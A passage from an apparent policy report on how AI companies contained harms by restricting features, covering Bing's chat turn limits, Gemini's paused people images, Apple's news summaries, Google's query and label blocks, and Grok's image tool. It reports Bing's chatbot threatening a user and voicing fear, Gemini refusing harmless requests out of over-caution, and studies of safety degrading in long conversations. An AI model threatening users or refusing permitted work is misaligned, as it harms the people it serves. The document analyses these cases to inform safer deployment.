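Some of the worst replies came early in a conversation. The Associated Press found the chatbot responding defensively after a handful of questions. Marvin von Hagen, a Munich student who had published Bing's hidden instructions, asked it a single question about himself and its rules. It replied that its rules mattered more than not harming him, and added "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". It had just searched the web for his name and found his posts about the instructions, so the search results probably provoked the reply, rather than a long history. In another exchange that Willison reproduces, a user pointed out that the chatbot could not remember an earlier session. By the fifth turn, which the cap would still have allowed, it had written that it was sad and scared and was asking why it had to be Bing Search.

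In the *Avatar* quarrel, the line about wasting time came no earlier than the user's eighth message. A cap just below the 15 turns where Microsoft had located the problem would not have prevented it, but a cap of five would have. Microsoft's wide safety margin was therefore useful.

In the early failures, users were asking the chatbot about itself. Microsoft appears to have acted on this as well. On the day of the cap, the chatbot stopped discussing Bing's AI, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*. Later research supports this second restriction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a finding that models drift from their usual character particularly when they reflect on themselves or talk to vulnerable users. Since both restrictions began together, an outsider cannot tell how much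 of the improvement came from the cap.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that it was disingenuous of Microsoft to call the failures a matter of tone, since the chatbot defamed people and could suggest that users harm others. He blamed Microsoft for removing safeguards that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Willison similarly guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, whereas OpenAI had trained its model on human ratings. If they were right, the root cause was the chatbot's training, and long conversations exposed the problem because its good behaviour depended on instructions that have less effect as a conversation gets longer.

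Microsoft could not have shown by counting cases that the limit had high coverage, because the "handful of cases" it mentioned was too small and was not a random sample. Some of those cases did not fit the pattern. The better argument for the limit is that the harm was mostly mild, so by the comparison in the previous section, a restriction with moderate coverage could still be better than a shutdown. A shutdown would have been a fairly small loss to the testers, since they still had ordinary Bing search. But it would have ended the test that revealed the fault, and Microsoft said its internal testing would not typically find such long sessions. If the chatbot had been giving dangerous medical advice, the failures within five turns would have been a strong reason to withdraw it.

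### Raising the limit in steps

Microsoft announced the increases in its own posts and in its executives' messages on Twitter.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

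Each increase is a small experiment in which the operator allows somewhat longer conversations and can restore the previous limit if the hostile replies return. It is easy enough to change the limit by accident. Two days after the rise to eight turns, reported in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), the limit slipped back to six. Microsoft's Mikhail Parakhin apologised for the error in a message quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*. When his colleague Yusuf Mehdi announced the increase to ten turns, he wrote that steady progress in quality gave the company confidence to expand the testing, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). Microsoft did not publish the rate of bad replies at any step, so its word is the only evidence that each experiment succeeded.

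The most important increase was to 15 turns, which Neowin's *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150* (2023) reported on 13 March. It came 24 days after the cap began and again allowed conversations of the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble, so the cap could no longer be the main protection. The cap had given Microsoft time to fix the system, in particular by tagging the text to show the model who had said what. The limit was 20 by the end of March, as Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) noted, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) dates the last increase to 1 June.

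The cap cut off conversations that users wanted to continue. Within a week, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that many testers wanted longer chats back, for searching as well as for talking. Ordinary searches had also been counting towards the daily limit, which had no safety benefit, and Microsoft soon stopped counting them. The ban on discussing Bing restricted users further, and WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* reported that the chatbot now declined many questions with a stock apology. In early March, Microsoft said it had relaxed behaviour that had limited replies unnecessarily.

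Only usage logs from before the cap can show how many conversations it would cut short. After the cap, a conversation that would have run to 12 turns is recorded as having five. The same problem affects a claim from October 2023, when some users asked for 40 or 50 turns for work such as research papers and a Microsoft executive replied that nobody reached the limit of 30, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). People who had learned to work within 30 turns, or had moved to another chatbot, would not have appeared in his data as users who reached the limit.

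### Conversation length since 2023

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged a more serious form of the problem, in which ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. The model may at first direct a suicidal user to a hotline, then many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should prevent. ChatGPT was already suggesting breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported OpenAI's later claim that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

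By May 2026, ChatGPT was carrying some context from one chat to the next, nearly the opposite of Microsoft's approach of clearing it. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later chats for a limited time. A question about medicine doses may look harmless in a new session, but not if the user spoke of suicide the day before. Five-turn sessions with no memory would erase that warning. In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the changes improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates, so the remaining failures could be few or many.

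Recent measurements confirm that conversation length matters, but they also show that a turn limit would miss failures that occur early. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safety declined with length when users kept pressuring the model. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found a similar rise in concerning replies across simulated mental-health conversations, but in one group these replies appeared just after the first turn and persisted. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested 4,000 conversations in which a user said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe answers rose from 26% on the first turn to 63% on the second, then fell to 53% on the third, so a five-turn cap would not have prevented any of them.

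What users say may explain a chatbot's failures better than the number of turns does. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against an answer. Bing's testers also pushed back, about the date or the chatbot's mistakes, and long conversations gave them more chances to do so.

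Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. They compared how 23 models behaved after a real coding session of 1,242 turns and after meaningless filler of the same length. After the real session, 17 of the models clearly departed from their usual assistant manner, for example by naming a favourite programming language instead of disclaiming preferences. The change was often present at the earliest point measured and did not build up steadily. Compaction, in which the software summarises earlier text to save space, did not reliably reverse it, but inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role reversed it in nearly every model tested. An operator with Bing's problem today might therefore try a reminder before capping conversation length, since a reminder would barely inconvenience users. The study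 did not measure threats or dangerous advice, so the operator would have to test whether a reminder also prevents those.

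## Gemini's images of people and Apple's news summaries

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people because some of them were historically inaccurate. In January 2025, Apple suspended AI summaries of news alerts because some had attributed false claims to the BBC. Both companies switched off one kind of output and kept the rest of the product running. Google restricted the kind of output in which the fault had appeared. Apple's fault could arise in any summary, but the company switched off only those in which a mistake did the most damage.

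### Why Google paused pictures of people

Google added image generation to the Gemini app in early February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures that featured people of various ethnicities and often left out white people, as Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

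The next day, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, because its users live all over the world. But Google had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog" or people in a particular historical setting. Second, the model had over time become much more cautious than Google intended, and it refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

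The pause suited the variety problem well. The tuning varied the people in a picture, so it could only cause mistakes in pictures of people, and blocking all of those prevented the mistakes wherever Google's software recognised the requests. A ban on historical scenes alone would have taken less away from users, but it would not have covered the request for a white veterinarian. The pause also blocked pictures that Gemini would have got right, such as those of football players or dog walkers, but the feature was three weeks old, so few people can have depended on it.

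Google could have removed the tuning instead, but that had its own risks. Raghavan said the company had also tuned the feature to avoid violent or sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Even if engineers could have removed only the part that added variety, a user who asked for football players might have received people of a single ethnicity. Google needed a model that added variety only when appropriate, and building one took longer than deleting an instruction.

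The pause did less to fix Gemini's over-caution. Blocking more requests can make refusals equal across groups, but it cannot give users the pictures they were wrongly refused. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group, but after 22 February it refused them for every group. He did not say that the over-caution was limited to requests for pictures of people, so Gemini may still have refused some harmless requests for other pictures.

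Users also criticised Gemini's written answers in the same weeks, but Google did not include text in the pause and only gave a warning about it. In a memo quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes and more testing, which suggests that he saw a problem in how Google built and released the product as well as in the image feature. Raghavan warned that both text and images could be unreliable on current events and "hot-button topics", and recommended Google Search for those.

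If the pictures and the written answers went wrong for a shared reason, such as poor guidelines on sensitive subjects, the pause contained only part of the harm. Leaving the text on was still reasonable. Unlike the bad pictures, the bad answers did not belong to one easily recognised kind of output, and switching off all text would have meant switching off Gemini. The reported harm, mostly offence and embarrassment, did not justify that.

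### How the pictures came back

Google announced on 28 August 2024 that Gemini would again generate images of people, as SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini with new image generation model, custom Gem chatbots* (2024) reported that day. The pause had lasted just over six months. Google's *New in Gemini* said the feature would return "over the coming days" in early access for paying Gemini Advanced, Business and Enterprise users, starting in English. Non-paying users received the new image model, Imagen 3, but could not yet generate images of people with it, according to Engadget's *Gemini will soon generate AI images of people again*.

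Google restored Gemini's images of people to groups of users in steps, as Microsoft had done with longer Bing conversations. If the repair failed, a small group would produce fewer bad pictures. Google used paying users to test its repair, whereas xAI later limited Grok's image tool to paying users to contain a harm.

The new version still excluded photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Google said it had made technical improvements and extended its test sets and its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It published no error rates, so outsiders could not tell how often the new model still got historical scenes wrong. They also could not tell which change had helped, because Google had both replaced the model and changed its tests.

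### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple's notification summaries, which users can turn off, combine several alerts from one app into a short text on the lock screen. They are part of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for newer iPhones, iPads and Macs. On 21 November 2024, a summary of three New York Times stories included the words "Netanyahu arrested", according to a screenshot that the BBC reported but could not verify. The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister.

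In December, within days of the feature's launch in the UK, a summary of BBC alerts included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the murder of an American insurance executive, but he had not shot himself. The other two items in the summary, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate, so a reader had little reason to doubt the one about Mangione. The BBC complained to Apple. On 3 January 2025, further summaries of its alerts included false claims that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, when the match was still hours away, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

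Apple first responded on 6 January. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*, it promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would make clearer when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Such a label does not restrict what the system produces. It could have protected the BBC's reputation a little, since readers would have known that Apple's software had written the false line. But the line would still have been false, and readers would have had to open the alert to check it, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, objected that labelling "just transfers the responsibility to users".

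Ten days later, Apple changed course and said that summaries for the "News & Entertainment" category would be "temporarily unavailable" in the latest test versions of its software, according to its statement in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Summaries for other apps would continue, in italics. An update to Willison (2024) dates the news to 16 January.

Apple released the public version, iOS 18.3, on 27 January, according to MacRumors' *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements* (2025). This was more than six weeks after the BBC's complaint. Most of that time passed before Apple decided to act, but the system's design added to the delay. The summarising model runs on the device, and Apple delivered the restriction as a software update, so a phone could apparently keep summarising news until its owner installed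 it. Google, by contrast, could change Gemini for everyone on its own servers. An operator whose model runs on customers' devices needs a remote switch for each feature to meet Microsoft's target of containing an incident within 60 minutes.

Apple's restriction covered news apps such as those of the BBC and CNN, but also Disney+, YouTube, Apple Music and GarageBand, Apple's app for recording music, according to iDrop News' *Apple Shuts Down AI News Summaries in Third iOS 18.3 Beta*. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new* suggests that Apple may have included entertainment because apps such as YouTube and Podcasts often send alerts that look like headlines. That doesn't explain why GarageBand was included. Users lost little from such a wide restriction, because they still received the original notifications.

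Apple's block covered nearly all of the harm that the BBC had complained about. Apple could block summaries by app, without a classifier to judge whether each alert was news, so a news app's alert could not escape the block through unusual wording. The summariser could still process a headline in an emailed newsletter or a friend's message, but the result would not appear as an alert from the publisher's own app.

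### Where errors arise and where they do damage

The fault in Apple's news summaries could also occur in its summaries of emails and messages. Apple (2024) describes a language model with about 3 billion weights, which runs on the device and handles several tasks. For each task, the software adds an adapter, a small module that adjusts the model without changing the rest of it. Apple trained adapters for summaries of emails, messages and notifications. Months before the BBC complained, Apple had acknowledged that summaries "occasionally remove important nuance". Shortening a report of an arrest warrant to "Netanyahu arrested" is an error of this kind.

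A simple comparison explains how Apple could still be right to suspend only some summaries. Suppose that a share *e* of the summaries in a category are false, that each false one does damage *d* on average, and that an average summary is worth *v* to its reader. The operator should switch the category off if

*ed* > *v*

A category can fail this test because errors are common in it or because each error does a lot of damage. Google acted because *e* was high, since the mistakes caused by the variety tuning appeared in pictures of people. Apple's *e* may have been much the same for every app, so the differences in *d* mattered more. If 2% of summaries are false and a summary is worth one cent (both numbers are invented), the operator should switch off any category in which a false summary does more than 50 cents of damage on average. A garbled message about dinner probably does less damage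 than that, and a false report of a suicide attempt under the BBC's name does far more.

Errors in news summaries do more damage than errors in summaries of personal messages. Readers trust the publisher whose logo they see, and many may read the same alert. The errors also harm people who never chose to use the feature, such as Mangione, Nadal and the BBC's journalists. Someone who receives a strange summary of a friend's message knows the friend, will probably open the message, and can ask what it meant.

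An operator that sets its boundary by severity also has to weight each incident by its damage when it measures coverage. Suppose that news makes up 5% of all summaries and that errors are equally common everywhere. Suspending news summaries blocks only 5% of the false summaries. But if a false news summary does 100 times as much damage as any other, that 5% accounts for 84% of the harm. If it does only ten times as much, that falls to 34%. The result depends heavily on how much more damage a false news summary does than other false summaries, which nobody has measured.

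An operator that sets the boundary by severity can act before it knows the cause, as the school district in Austin wanted Waymo to do. It can also act when no narrow cause exists. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee that a model would never make things up. If any summary can be false, setting the boundary by cause would mean disabling the whole feature. Willison argued that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. That argument applies to news, but people can reasonably accept a higher risk of error in a summary of their own group chat.

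The objection is that the fault remains wherever else the model is used. In February 2026, a year after Apple suspended its news summaries, *On-Device Foundational Biases*, by the non-profit AI Forensics, reported tests of Apple's on-device model on 900 ambiguous social scenarios. The model invented a connection in 15% of them, and 72% of these inventions followed a stereotype. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives the example of a text that mentioned two clients but did not specify which one had tested positive. The summary attributed the result to the gay client. The article also points out that the suspension had not covered personal and professional messages.

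The researchers wrote their test messages to be ambiguous, as AppleInsider observes, so the 15% is not an error rate for ordinary notifications. They also used Apple's developer interface to reach the model, so they may not have tested the exact setup that summarises notifications. But the study shows that the underlying model could produce damaging errors outside the news. A lower error rate was also possible, because a Google model a third of the size invented connections in only 6% of the same scenarios.

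Apple's restriction covered a false darts result but not a false summary about a client's medical test, which could do more damage. One reason may be that people report more errors where more people see them, and the BBC has a press office and an audience of millions. A restriction based on complaints can therefore cover the most publicized errors rather than the most harmful ones. Apple invites users to report bad summaries, but when the BBC first wrote about the problem, Apple had not said how many reports it had received.

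Apple could have reduced this problem by ranking app categories by the worst plausible error, whether or not anyone had complained. Health, banking and home-security apps would presumably have ranked high, and suspending their summaries would have cost users as little as it cost news readers, because the original notifications were always available. Private messages are harder because a single app carries both jokes and medical results. Apple would have needed to estimate the error rate for them using test messages or volunteers. The suspension was a good way to contain the harm to news readers and publishers, but the lack of a similar outcry about message summaries was poor evidence that they were safe.

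### Restoring the summaries with warnings

Apple later replaced its ban on news summaries with warnings, while still treating news differently from other notifications. It brought the summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 on 22 July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), and released the finished software on 15 September, according to Apple. Users now had to choose whether to turn on summaries for news and entertainment. Those who turned them on saw a red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Summaries from news apps also carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which 9to5Mac found on no other category.

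The warnings reduce *d* in the comparison above, because a warned reader is less likely to believe a false line or to blame the publisher for it, but they don't change *e*. Apple had also introduced a new generation of its on-device model (Apple, 2025), which may have reduced *e*, but the company has said little about what it changed in the summaries. Reporters Without Borders had demanded that the feature stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, a standard that no language model could have met. Apple acknowledged in its own warning that the risk remained.

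There is little public evidence that the summaries have improved. A 9to5Mac writer had noticed about one wrong summary a week across all his apps in iOS 18, but a month after the release of iOS 26 he could not recall any since the feature's return. He had also struggled to find any reports of controversy. However, he would have noticed only errors that looked odd, so he could have missed false headlines that seemed plausible. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* described examples from the test version as anything from funny to confusing. Fewer people also see news summaries now that they are opt-in, so complaints could fall even if the error rate had stayed the same. To show that the repair had worked, Apple would have to publish error rates for the old and new models on the same set of real headlines.

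## Google's blocks on single queries and labels

In January 2026, Google stopped showing AI-written summaries for two search queries about liver tests, after the Guardian reported that they could mislead patients. In 2015, Google stopped its Photos app from labelling any picture "gorilla", after the app gave that label to two Black people. Both restrictions are much narrower than Apple's suspension of news summaries. The block on liver-test queries missed other wordings of the same question. The block on the "gorilla" label worked, and Google still had it in place eight years later.

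### The liver test summaries

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini models write above the ordinary search results. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) reports that when the Guardian searched for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the Overview gave "masses of numbers, little context" and took no account of the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. Another Overview suggested that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods. Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* reports that specialists called this the opposite of standard advice. In the same article, Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said that a patient who followed the Overview's suggestion might take in too few calories to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery.

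On 11 January, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the Overviews for that liver query and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo tried both two days later and got short excerpts from ordinary search results instead. But The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that the Guardian still got Overviews for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test). Google said it was reviewing those examples. Overviews on cancer and mental health also stayed up. According to *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026), Google's reason was that they linked to well-known and reputable sources.

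Google would not comment on individual removals. It said that its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and high-quality websites supported it. This doesn't address the main complaint about the liver summaries, that they left things out. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, told the Guardian that people can have normal results and still have serious liver disease, and that the Overviews did not warn them of this. A summary can therefore falsely reassure a patient even if every number in it is correct. Google says in its guide to the feature that, for many queries about health and other high-stakes subjects, Overviews will tell people when to seek expert advice.

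Hebditch called the removals "excellent news" but expected other wordings to still bring up misleading answers. Her larger objection, quoted in *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*, was that this was "nit-picking a single search result" while the wider problem of health Overviews remained.

### Why other wordings get through

Blocking a query does not change the system that wrote the bad answer. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, summarises Google's description of that system. Google finds and ranks web pages for the query and gives excerpts from them to the model. The model may also run related searches, then writes an answer from what it has found and links to pages that support it. Blocking one query stops this process only for that exact wording. Someone who types "lft reference range" still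 triggers it, and probably gets much the same pages and the same table of numbers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the feature, separates the question of when an Overview appears from whether its claims are faithful to their sources, and a query block affects only the first.

Five names for the test, four for the normal range and five ways of asking the question make 100 possible queries, before counting misspellings or other languages. Two blocked queries are 2% of those. They may account for far more than 2% of searches, because some wordings are much more popular than others, but only Google has the data to check.

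Some patients would have typed "lft reference range" anyway, so the block never covered them. Others may type a blocked query, see no summary and try again in different words, which is called displacement. Probably few do this, because the page shows no sign that anything is missing and still lists ordinary results. Most of the harm that remained after the removals was therefore probably to people who had never typed a blocked query. People who misuse a system deliberately, by contrast, look for ways around a block.

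Users could also still send the blocked queries to Google's AI without rewording them. Several hours after the Guardian's second article, the two "lft" queries no longer produced Overviews, but Google still offered to run them in AI Mode, its separate AI search feature. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* credits this check to TechCrunch. The check does not show whether Google had added two more strings to a list or made a wider change.

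Checking whether a wording produces misleading summaries takes repeated searches. Southern, writing for Search Engine Journal, points out that the same query can produce different summaries at different times. If a wording gives a misleading summary half the time, a single search has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five searches have about a 3% chance of all missing it. A tester who tries 100 wordings once each will miss many of the bad ones.

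### Google's wider restriction in 2024

Google had faced this problem before and had chosen a wider restriction. It launched AI Overviews in the US on 14 May 2024, and within days the feature had recommended eating one rock a day and listed glue as a pizza ingredient (SiliconANGLE, 2024). At the end of that month, Google wrote in a blog post, *AI Overviews*, that it doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one" but makes changes that help with broad sets of queries, including new ones. By then it had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical queries, limits on the use of satire and forum posts, and stricter conditions for showing Overviews on health queries.

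The same post mentions a separate process for removing individual Overviews that break Google's content policies. Google found such violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview. That figure is not an error rate, because a correct but incomplete list of liver values might not break any policy.

The wider restriction on health did not last long. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Showing More Health Related AI Overviews* (2024) reported on 25 June 2024, less than four weeks after the blog post, that many health queries were producing Overviews again, though more serious queries about heart attacks or cancers were not. The report was based on the impressions of some search specialists, not a study. If they were right, Google had sensibly drawn the line by severity, much as Apple later did with news. By January 2026, Overviews about cancer were appearing too.

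Restoring that boundary would have been a better response to the Guardian than removing two queries. Google could have withheld Overviews from every query about how to read a medical test. Users would have lost little, because they would still have had the ordinary results. One reason for doubt is that Google rates Overviews as about as accurate as featured snippets, the short excerpts it has long shown above other results. A snippet can also give a normal range without mentioning age or sex. But it comes from a single page, which the reader can open to find the missing context, whereas an Overview combines several pages and looks like a finished answer.

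### Changes since January

In November 2026, Google published the document that Schwartz summarises. It also covers the checks Google makes before showing a response and its continuing evaluation afterwards. Basing an answer on web pages helps to ensure that each number has a source, but the number may still not apply to the person reading it, as happened in the liver summaries.

AI Overviews now appear on more than 80% of Google searches, including misspelled ones, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *November 2026 Google Webmaster Report* (2026). This makes a list of blocked strings harder to maintain, because each misspelling is another string to block. Google has also begun testing pharmaceutical advertisements in AI Overviews and AI Mode in the US, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs*.

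Outside pressure has continued. In June, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews, according to *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026). In November, Liver UK (2026), which appears to be the British Liver Trust under a new name, joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and other charities in signing an open letter to the UK's minister for AI. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and for monitoring of its effect on patients. Hebditch's wider concern evidently persisted ten months after Google removed the two Overviews.

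### The gorilla label in Google Photos

Google Photos sorts pictures by what they show, so users can search for "cats" or "beach". In the summer of 2015, Jacky Alciné, a software developer in New York, found that the new app had grouped pictures of him and a friend, both Black, under the heading "Gorillas". He complained on Twitter. Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied about two hours later and asked permission to examine his account data, according to CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans*.

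Google stopped applying the label. According to BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*, Zunger said the company was also working on "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces. Google attributed the error to having too few photographs of Black people in its training data, so removing the label was meant to contain the harm while engineers worked on the cause.

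In 2018, Wired tested Google Photos with pictures of animals and found that Google was still suppressing labels for many primates, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google Photos Still Has a Problem with Gorillas* (2018). Google confirmed that it was blocking several such terms, including "gorilla". In a report collected by the AI Incident Database, a spokesperson called image labelling "still early" and "nowhere near perfect".

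The New York Times tested Google Photos again in 2023 with 44 pictures of people, animals and objects. PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023) reports that the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the pictures showed primates. Google said that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", and this time did not blame the state of the technology. No later test of the block appears to have been published.

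Unlike the liver block, this one had very high coverage, because Google controls which labels its software can apply but not how people phrase their questions. Once Google removes "gorilla" from the list, no picture of a person can get that label, however badly the model misclassifies it. The model could still apply "chimpanzee" or "monkey", which is presumably why Google blocked those words too.

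The restriction covered only the listed words. In 2020, researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation, found that Google's Vision AI, a separate image-recognition service, labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun" (AlgorithmWatch, *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*). Google apologised for that too (AlgorithmWatch, *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results*). The error shows that biased recognition can do damage through a word nobody thought to block, though it does not prove that the fault in Photos persisted, because the two products may not share a model.

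### How the temporary block became permanent

Google had little to gain from restoring the label and a lot to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a correctly labelled gorilla picture is worth one cent to its owner, that mislabelling another person would do $1 million of damage, and that users upload 1,000 pictures of people for every picture of a gorilla. For every 100 billion pictures of people, there would be 100 million of gorillas. Labelling those correctly would be worth $1 million, so a single error among the pictures of people would cancel the whole benefit. To show with 95% confidence that errors are rarer than that, Google would need to test the model on about 300 billion pictures of people without an error. Engineers could therefore have made the model much better and still been unable to justify lifting the block.

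On this reasoning, Google's decision in 2023 was defensible. But Google had announced a different decision in 2015, and the public learned of the later one because journalists had tested the app. The block also hid the fault, which removed much of the outside pressure to repair it. The test could not support PetaPixel's conclusion that Google "has not fixed anything", because a search for gorillas would come back empty whether or not the model still confused people with apes.

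To test whether the model still mislabels people as primates without exposing anyone to the error, Google's engineers could run it on photographs of consenting people, keep the primate labels hidden, and count how often the model would have applied one. If Google published the result, people could judge whether it had repaired its recognition of dark-skinned faces, which matters well beyond pictures of apes, whatever it decided about the label.

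A narrower restriction can be hard to design. For example, a rule allowing the label "gorilla" only in pictures without people would have depended on the software's ability to recognise people, and in 2015 the software had failed to recognise Alciné and his friend as people.

Users who wanted the label could no longer use it. Someone back from a zoo or a wildlife trip had to scroll through their pictures, and no message explained why the search had failed. Apple's Photos app had the same gap. The Times got a result for "gorilla" there only when the word itself appeared in a picture, such as one of Gorilla Tape. In *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019), a post on Apple's support forum, a user reported that "monkey" found nothing, while "animals" brought up all the animal pictures, including those of monkeys. Apple's software had evidently recognised the monkeys as animals, and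 only the specific search term was missing.

Silent blocks are also harder to detect when search is less predictable. Google has since added Ask Photos, a search tool based on Gemini, and *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports that users have complained about its inaccurate results. A failed search for a monkey could now be due to a block or an ordinary mistake. In August 2026, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) described a user's report that searching his own pictures for "weed", "cannabis" and "marijuana" returned nothing, while "hemp" found them. The outlet suspected Gemini's safety filters but could not explain why the older search failed too. If the report is right, the restriction blocked a harmless search and was easy to get round.

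### When to block a word or a query

Blocking a single query or label is right in the first hour, because it is quick and stops at least the example that newspaper readers are about to try. Google was right to remove the two liver Overviews at once, but stopping there would be a mistake, as Microsoft's warning about block lists implies.

One named person should be responsible for the block and start looking for variants of the blocked queries the same day. For the liver queries, that person could search Google's logs for other queries that led people to the same pages, add abbreviations and common misspellings, and run each query several times. Clinicians would then judge the answers. If other wordings also fail, the person responsible should extend the block from the exact queries to their subject, and test it on wordings that were not used to design it.

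The block also needs a deadline by which the owner should have to lift it on evidence of a repair, renew it for a fixed period, widen it, or make it permanent and tell users why. It should not lapse automatically, because the harm would return if nobody had repaired the system. With a one-year limit, Google would have had to make that choice about "gorilla" in 2016.

A permanent block is reasonable if the operator controls the full list of possible outputs, the blocked item is worth little, and a single error does great damage. The gorilla label meets all three conditions. A question about liver tests does not meet the first, because patients will always find wordings that the block does not cover.

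## Grok's image tool limited to paying users

In January 2026, xAI restricted the image tool of its chatbot Grok twice within a week, after users had made millions of sexualised pictures with it, including thousands that showed children. xAI first limited some image requests on the social network X to paying subscribers. Six days later, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer put real people into revealing clothing for any user. Users could still make such pictures in other ways after each restriction, and Malaysia and Indonesia restricted access to Grok.

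### Millions of images in public

xAI owns X, where Grok has a public account. Users could tag that account under somebody else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. This was free at first, with daily limits, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs or pose them sexually. Interest exploded on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times report, put Grok's output between then and 8 January at more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

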